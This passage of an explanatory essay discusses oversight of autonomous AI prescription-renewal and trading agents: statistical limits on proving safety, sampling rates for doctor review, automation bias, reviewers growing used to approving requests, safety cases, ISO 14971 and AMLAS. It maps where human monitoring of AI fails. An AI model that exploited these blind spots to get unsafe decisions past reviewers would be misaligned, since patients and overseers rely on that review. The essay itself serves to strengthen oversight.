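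These figures are upper limits, and the true rates may be far lower. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is. Regulators also advise against calculating how common a side effect is from voluntary reports, because many cases go unreported.

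Utah's pilot has that weakness, because Doctronic has to report only the harm it learns of. The agreement adds patient surveys in the final phase, but they measure satisfaction. If the company learned of only half the harmful renewals, the limit after 1,250 cases with no known harm would double to 3 ÷ (1,250 × 0.5), or 0.48%.

A safety study of the painkiller methoxyflurane, which was already on sale, also planned for 1,250 patients. According to *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, the researchers expected a few patients to have liver problems regardless of which drug they received, so they added comparison groups. Utah's agreement does not provide for a comparison group, so a handful of hospital admissions among Doctronic's patients would be hard to interpret.

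Showing that fewer than 1 renewal in 10,000 causes harm would take 30,000 clean cases. Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, a pace at which it would need more than 37 years. Regulators could shorten this by allowing more renewals as clean cases accumulate. If they allowed n/3 autonomous renewals a month, where n is the number of clean cases so far, even a harm rate at the upper limit of 3/n would mean an average of one harmful renewal a month. After 1,250 clean cases, the monthly allowance would be about 417, and it would grow by a third after each clean month. The total would pass 30,000 clean cases in the twelfth month.

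This plan would need almost 10,000 renewals in its final month, far more than Doctronic handles now, and someone would have to contact every patient afterwards to ask about harm.

### What a monthly sample catches

In the final phase, Utah's doctors check 5–10% of renewals each month. If ten renewals in a month are harmful, a random 5% sample has a 40% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95^10), and a 10% sample has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10).

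After three such months, a 5% sample has a 79% chance of having caught at least one harmful renewal. By then 30 patients have received harmful renewals, and doctors have reviewed an average of 1.5 of those renewals. The figures also assume that doctors recognise every harmful renewal they see. If they recognise 80%, the chance of catching one in the first month falls from 40% to 34%.

Reviewers see more harmful decisions for the same effort when they choose cases by risk. Suppose a system issues 1,000 prescription renewals a month, and ten are harmful. Fifty of the renewals are for blood thinners, and five of the harmful ones are in that group. A random sample of 50 renewals would include half a harmful one on average, while a review of all the blood thinner renewals would include five. Some cases should still be chosen at random, because reviewers can't target risks they haven't thought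 of.

### What a slow reaction costs

Knight Capital lost about $460 million in 45 minutes, or roughly $10 million a minute. At that rate, five minutes spent noticing the fault, deciding what to do and disconnecting the router would have cost about $50 million. An automatic control that acted within five seconds would have held the loss to less than $1 million. The loss did not build up evenly, but a five-minute human response would still be expensive after any plausible correction for that.

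The same multiplication works for prescriptions, with time measured in days. If a system approves 100,000 renewals a year and 0.24% of them harm the patient, it issues 240 harmful renewals a year, or four or five a week. If a doctor reviews each renewal a week later, four or five patients will have spent up to a week taking a drug that is wrong for them. A phone call at that point prevents most of the harm from a drug that slowly damages the kidneys, but it may come too late for a patient taking a blood thinner.

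### Three checks on the same record

Suppose an AI system, a doctor and a pharmacist each miss 10% of unsafe prescriptions. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same one is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

If three checks each miss 10% of unsafe prescriptions, and their errors are independent, one in 1,000 unsafe prescriptions gets past all three. But if all three rely on the same faulty record, they may all miss the same 100, so the combined miss rate is still 10% and 100 times as many patients are at risk.

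Checkers can make the same mistake even when they judge independently, because some cases are hard for everyone. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists read lung samples with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and in 93 of those 120 the pathologist gave the same wrong answer. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI.

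The AI was still clearly useful, since it helped pathologists correct 477 wrong diagnoses and its errors turned only 12 right ones wrong. But an autonomous system relies on human reviewers to catch its errors, and the pathologists did this poorly, reaching the right diagnosis in only 26 of the 120 readings where the AI was wrong.

### How well people check an AI's advice

Automation bias makes the problem worse because reviewers repeat AI mistakes they would have avoided alone. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The researchers planted errors in the advice half of them received on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning,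 against 85% for the others, and the gap was 14 percentage points after adjustment. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The first group's scores also include the three cases with sound advice, so the effect of reading a wrong answer was probably much larger than 14 points.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

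Other experiments found smaller effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found clear automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure seemed to make the bias more severe but did not make it more frequent.

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) is the closest experiment to a pharmacist's check. Thirty American pharmacists compared photographs of dispensed pills with reference images. Without help, they rejected 81% of the wrong drugs. When an AI correctly flagged the error, they rejected 92%, or 96% if it also displayed its level of certainty. When the AI wrongly approved the drug, they rejected 77% without the certainty display and 83% with it. But each pharmacist saw only two wrong approvals, so that gap amounts to two decisions out of 30. The experiment is therefore good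 evidence that correct advice helps pharmacists, but not that displaying uncertainty protects them from wrong advice.

In all these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than a good system would be. The mammogram suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and the pharmacists' AI was wrong about a fifth of the time. Rare errors could be harder to catch, because reviewers would get used to approving the AI's suggestions.

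Showing reviewers which AI advice is more likely to be wrong is a promising way to improve human review. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors read ChatGPT's advice on six cases, with errors planted in the advice on three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each piece of advice, based on three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, though the true benefit could plausibly be between 1 and 14 points.

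The evidence is mixed on another possible remedy, asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) cites one experiment in which doctors diagnosed more accurately when they decided first, and another in which veterinary radiologists did worse because they rarely changed their first answer.

### Where each control works

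Prior review works best when decisions are few, a delay does little damage and the reviewer knows something the AI does not. First prescriptions often meet those conditions, at least where the doctor can examine the patient, but fast trading never does. Prior review also becomes less effective as volume grows, a failure that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls oversight saturation. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity have both told the American government that users of their products who see many approval requests start to accept them without scrutiny. Microsoft argues that people should review only high-impact or uncertain actions.

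Microsoft's approach depends on the system recognising when it is uncertain. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues argue in *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) that an autonomous prescriber needs calibrated confidence, meaning that when it is 99% confident, it is right 99% of the time. Language models tend to be overconfident. Most of the 136 American prescribers they surveyed would not permit autonomous prescribing without calibrated confidence. Only 24% supported autonomous renewal of low-risk drugs for uncomplicated patients, and 5% or fewer supported autonomous first prescriptions. The researchers recruited respondents through email lists, so these percentages may not represent the profession.

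According to the full title of *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), withholding uncertain answers also increases false negatives, cases in which a clinician misses a condition the patient has.

Retrospective review is better at finding patterns than at protecting individual patients, so it suits cases where harm is slow and reversible. Its value depends on who does it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that nobody who benefits from an approval should check it, but Doctronic's reviewers work for Doctronic. Regulators could test any company's reviewers by adding made-up unsafe renewals to their queue and counting how many they miss. The measured rate would replace the 10% assumed in the calculation above.

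Hard limits work when someone can express the danger as a number in advance, as with Pablo Garcia's 38½ tablets or Citigroup's mistaken basket. They don't catch a normal dose of the wrong drug or a normal-sized order for an unsuitable option.

An automatic stop needs a fast, reliable signal and a safe state for the system to stop in. A trading firm usually has both, but an insulin pump has no safe state. A prescription renewal service can stop safely only if doctors are ready to take over. At 100,000 renewals a year, about 274 requests arrive each day, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take nearly 23 hours of doctors' time. The service would need about three extra doctors on call, or patients would start to run out of tablets.

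### Safety cases and ISO 14971

Engineers in other dangerous industries combine such controls and calculations in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. The argument starts from one claim, such as "this system renews blood pressure drugs at least as safely as a clinic does", and divides it into smaller claims until test results or other evidence can support each one. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha explosion, which killed 167 people.

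People writing a safety case can also end up justifying what they already believe. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that its safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. A company that points to a year without reported harm could make the same mistake, so somebody independent has to try to refute its safety case.

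Medical device makers already do much of this work under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing risk. The maker lists the hazards, estimates how likely each is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be, and compares the result with limits it has set in advance. It then reduces the risks, first by changing the design, next by adding protective measures such as alarms, and last by warning users. After launch, it must keep collecting information and revising its estimates.

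Suppose, for example, that 1 renewal in 1,000 goes to a patient with a dangerously high potassium level that the system cannot detect, and that 1 in 50 of those patients suffers serious harm. The risk of serious harm is then 1 in 50,000 per renewal, or two patients a year if the system handles 100,000 renewals annually. Requiring a recent blood test that caught 90% of these patients would reduce the expected number to one every five years. A warning on the screen would probably prevent much less harm. The standard does not specify what risk is acceptable, so two companies could both follow it and reach different answers.

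### AMLAS and the sepsis experiments

ISO 14971 was not designed around machine learning, and the University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) fills part of that gap. In its six stages, developers define the model's role in the wider system, set its safety requirements, and then gather evidence about the data, the training, the tests of the finished model and its behaviour once installed. Each stage supplies one part of the safety case.

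York researchers have worked through such arguments for AI that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The best-known system, the AI Clinician, used reinforcement learning on old hospital records. It sorts patients into 750 states and picks one of 25 treatment combinations for each (*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 2023). In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), the system's creators defended its safety by noting that they had limited it to choices doctors made relatively often.

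That limit is sensible, but a series of common doses can still be dangerous. A York team led by Yan Jia studied the hazard of a sudden change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. They wrote a requirement based on this hazard, adjusted how a sepsis model learned so that it avoided such changes, and presented the results as part of a safety case. In 2022 researchers from Imperial College London and York defined four hazards and checked the AI Clinician against them. It recommended fewer hazardous treatments than doctors had given for three of the hazards, and there was no significant difference for the fourth. A retrained version was safer still.

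The tests used past records, so they cannot show how patients would have fared under the AI's choices. But the approach produces a much more useful claim than an overall accuracy score, because a doctor can read the list of hazards and notice what is missing. The approach is harder to apply to a prescribing or trading agent that runs on another company's language model, because the company using the model usually cannot inspect its training data.

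### When the model changes

All this evidence is about one version of a system. Doctronic's plan, attached to the agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, provides for regular updates and for using patients' outcomes in the AI's training. It does not require doctors to resume prior review after an update, so the version that works alone could differ from the one they checked.

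After a small change, a company can avoid repeating all its testing by running the old and new versions on the same stored cases and having doctors examine only those in which the decisions differ. If the versions agree in all of 3,000 cases, the rule of three puts the share of changed decisions below 0.1%. This comparison can miss some problems, because a stored interview contains only the answers to the old version's questions. If the new version stops asking about dizziness, the records will not show which patients would have failed to mention it. A short return to prior review would help catch such omissions.

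American device law has a suitable procedure for updates. Since 2022 the FDA has been able to authorise a plan for future changes together with the device. The maker describes each intended change, how it will be tested and what result the change must achieve, and needs no new application if it keeps to the plan. In finance, RTS 6 requires European firms to retest trading algorithms before a substantial update. Both rules are hard to follow if a supplier changes its language model without notice, so contracts should let the firm keep a fixed version until it has tested the next one.

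### Proof before use and duties during use

Medical regulators usually require proof before a product reaches patients. Financial regulators let a firm decide when its software is ready, then hold it responsible for controls and supervision for as long as it trades, under rules such as RTS 6 and Rule 15c3-5. This difference is reasonable because firms can often repay a trading loss, and a trading strategy may be out of date before a two-year trial could finish. But any trial can miss a rare fault, as the insulin pump recalls showed, and a duty to supervise does little to help a customer after her agent has lost her savings.

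Utah's pilots are closer to the financial model than to ordinary device regulation, because patients use the systems while the evidence accumulates. LaRocco and colleagues report that the FDA has not cleared any autonomous prescribing service, and they know of only one published prospective trial of autonomous AI prescribing. In that trial, an algorithm prescribed a drug to prevent a transplant complication, and doctors could veto its prescriptions.

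A convincing safety case for either kind of agent would need proof before use and monitoring afterwards:

| What it must show | Renewal agent | Trading agent |
|---|---|---|
| A limited task | Named drugs, stable patients, a maximum number of renewals between visits | Named products, a maximum account size, no borrowed money |
| Enough information | Recent results for every drug that needs blood tests | Current prices and positions, and the customer's finances |
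| Few harmful decisions | Clean cases in each drug group, with every patient followed up | Simulated trading on thousands of realistic instructions, including in past crashes |
| Small consequences | Dose limits and short first supplies | Caps on orders, daily trading and total losses, outside the model's control |
| A safe stop | Doctors ready to take over | A kill switch, and a plan for positions left open |
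| No hidden shared bias | Comparison with similar patients whose doctors renew their drugs | Tests with many copies of the model trading at once |

An agent that writes first prescriptions would also have to show that its diagnoses are right, which would require independent doctors to examine a sample of patients in person.

For prescription renewals, the claim about information is the hardest to support today. The remedy is expensive but straightforward, which is to obtain the test results or exclude the drugs that depend on them. For trading agents, the claim about many copies acting together is the hardest to support. No broker can test it alone, so the model's supplier or a regulator would have to, and no current rule makes either of them responsible for doing so.
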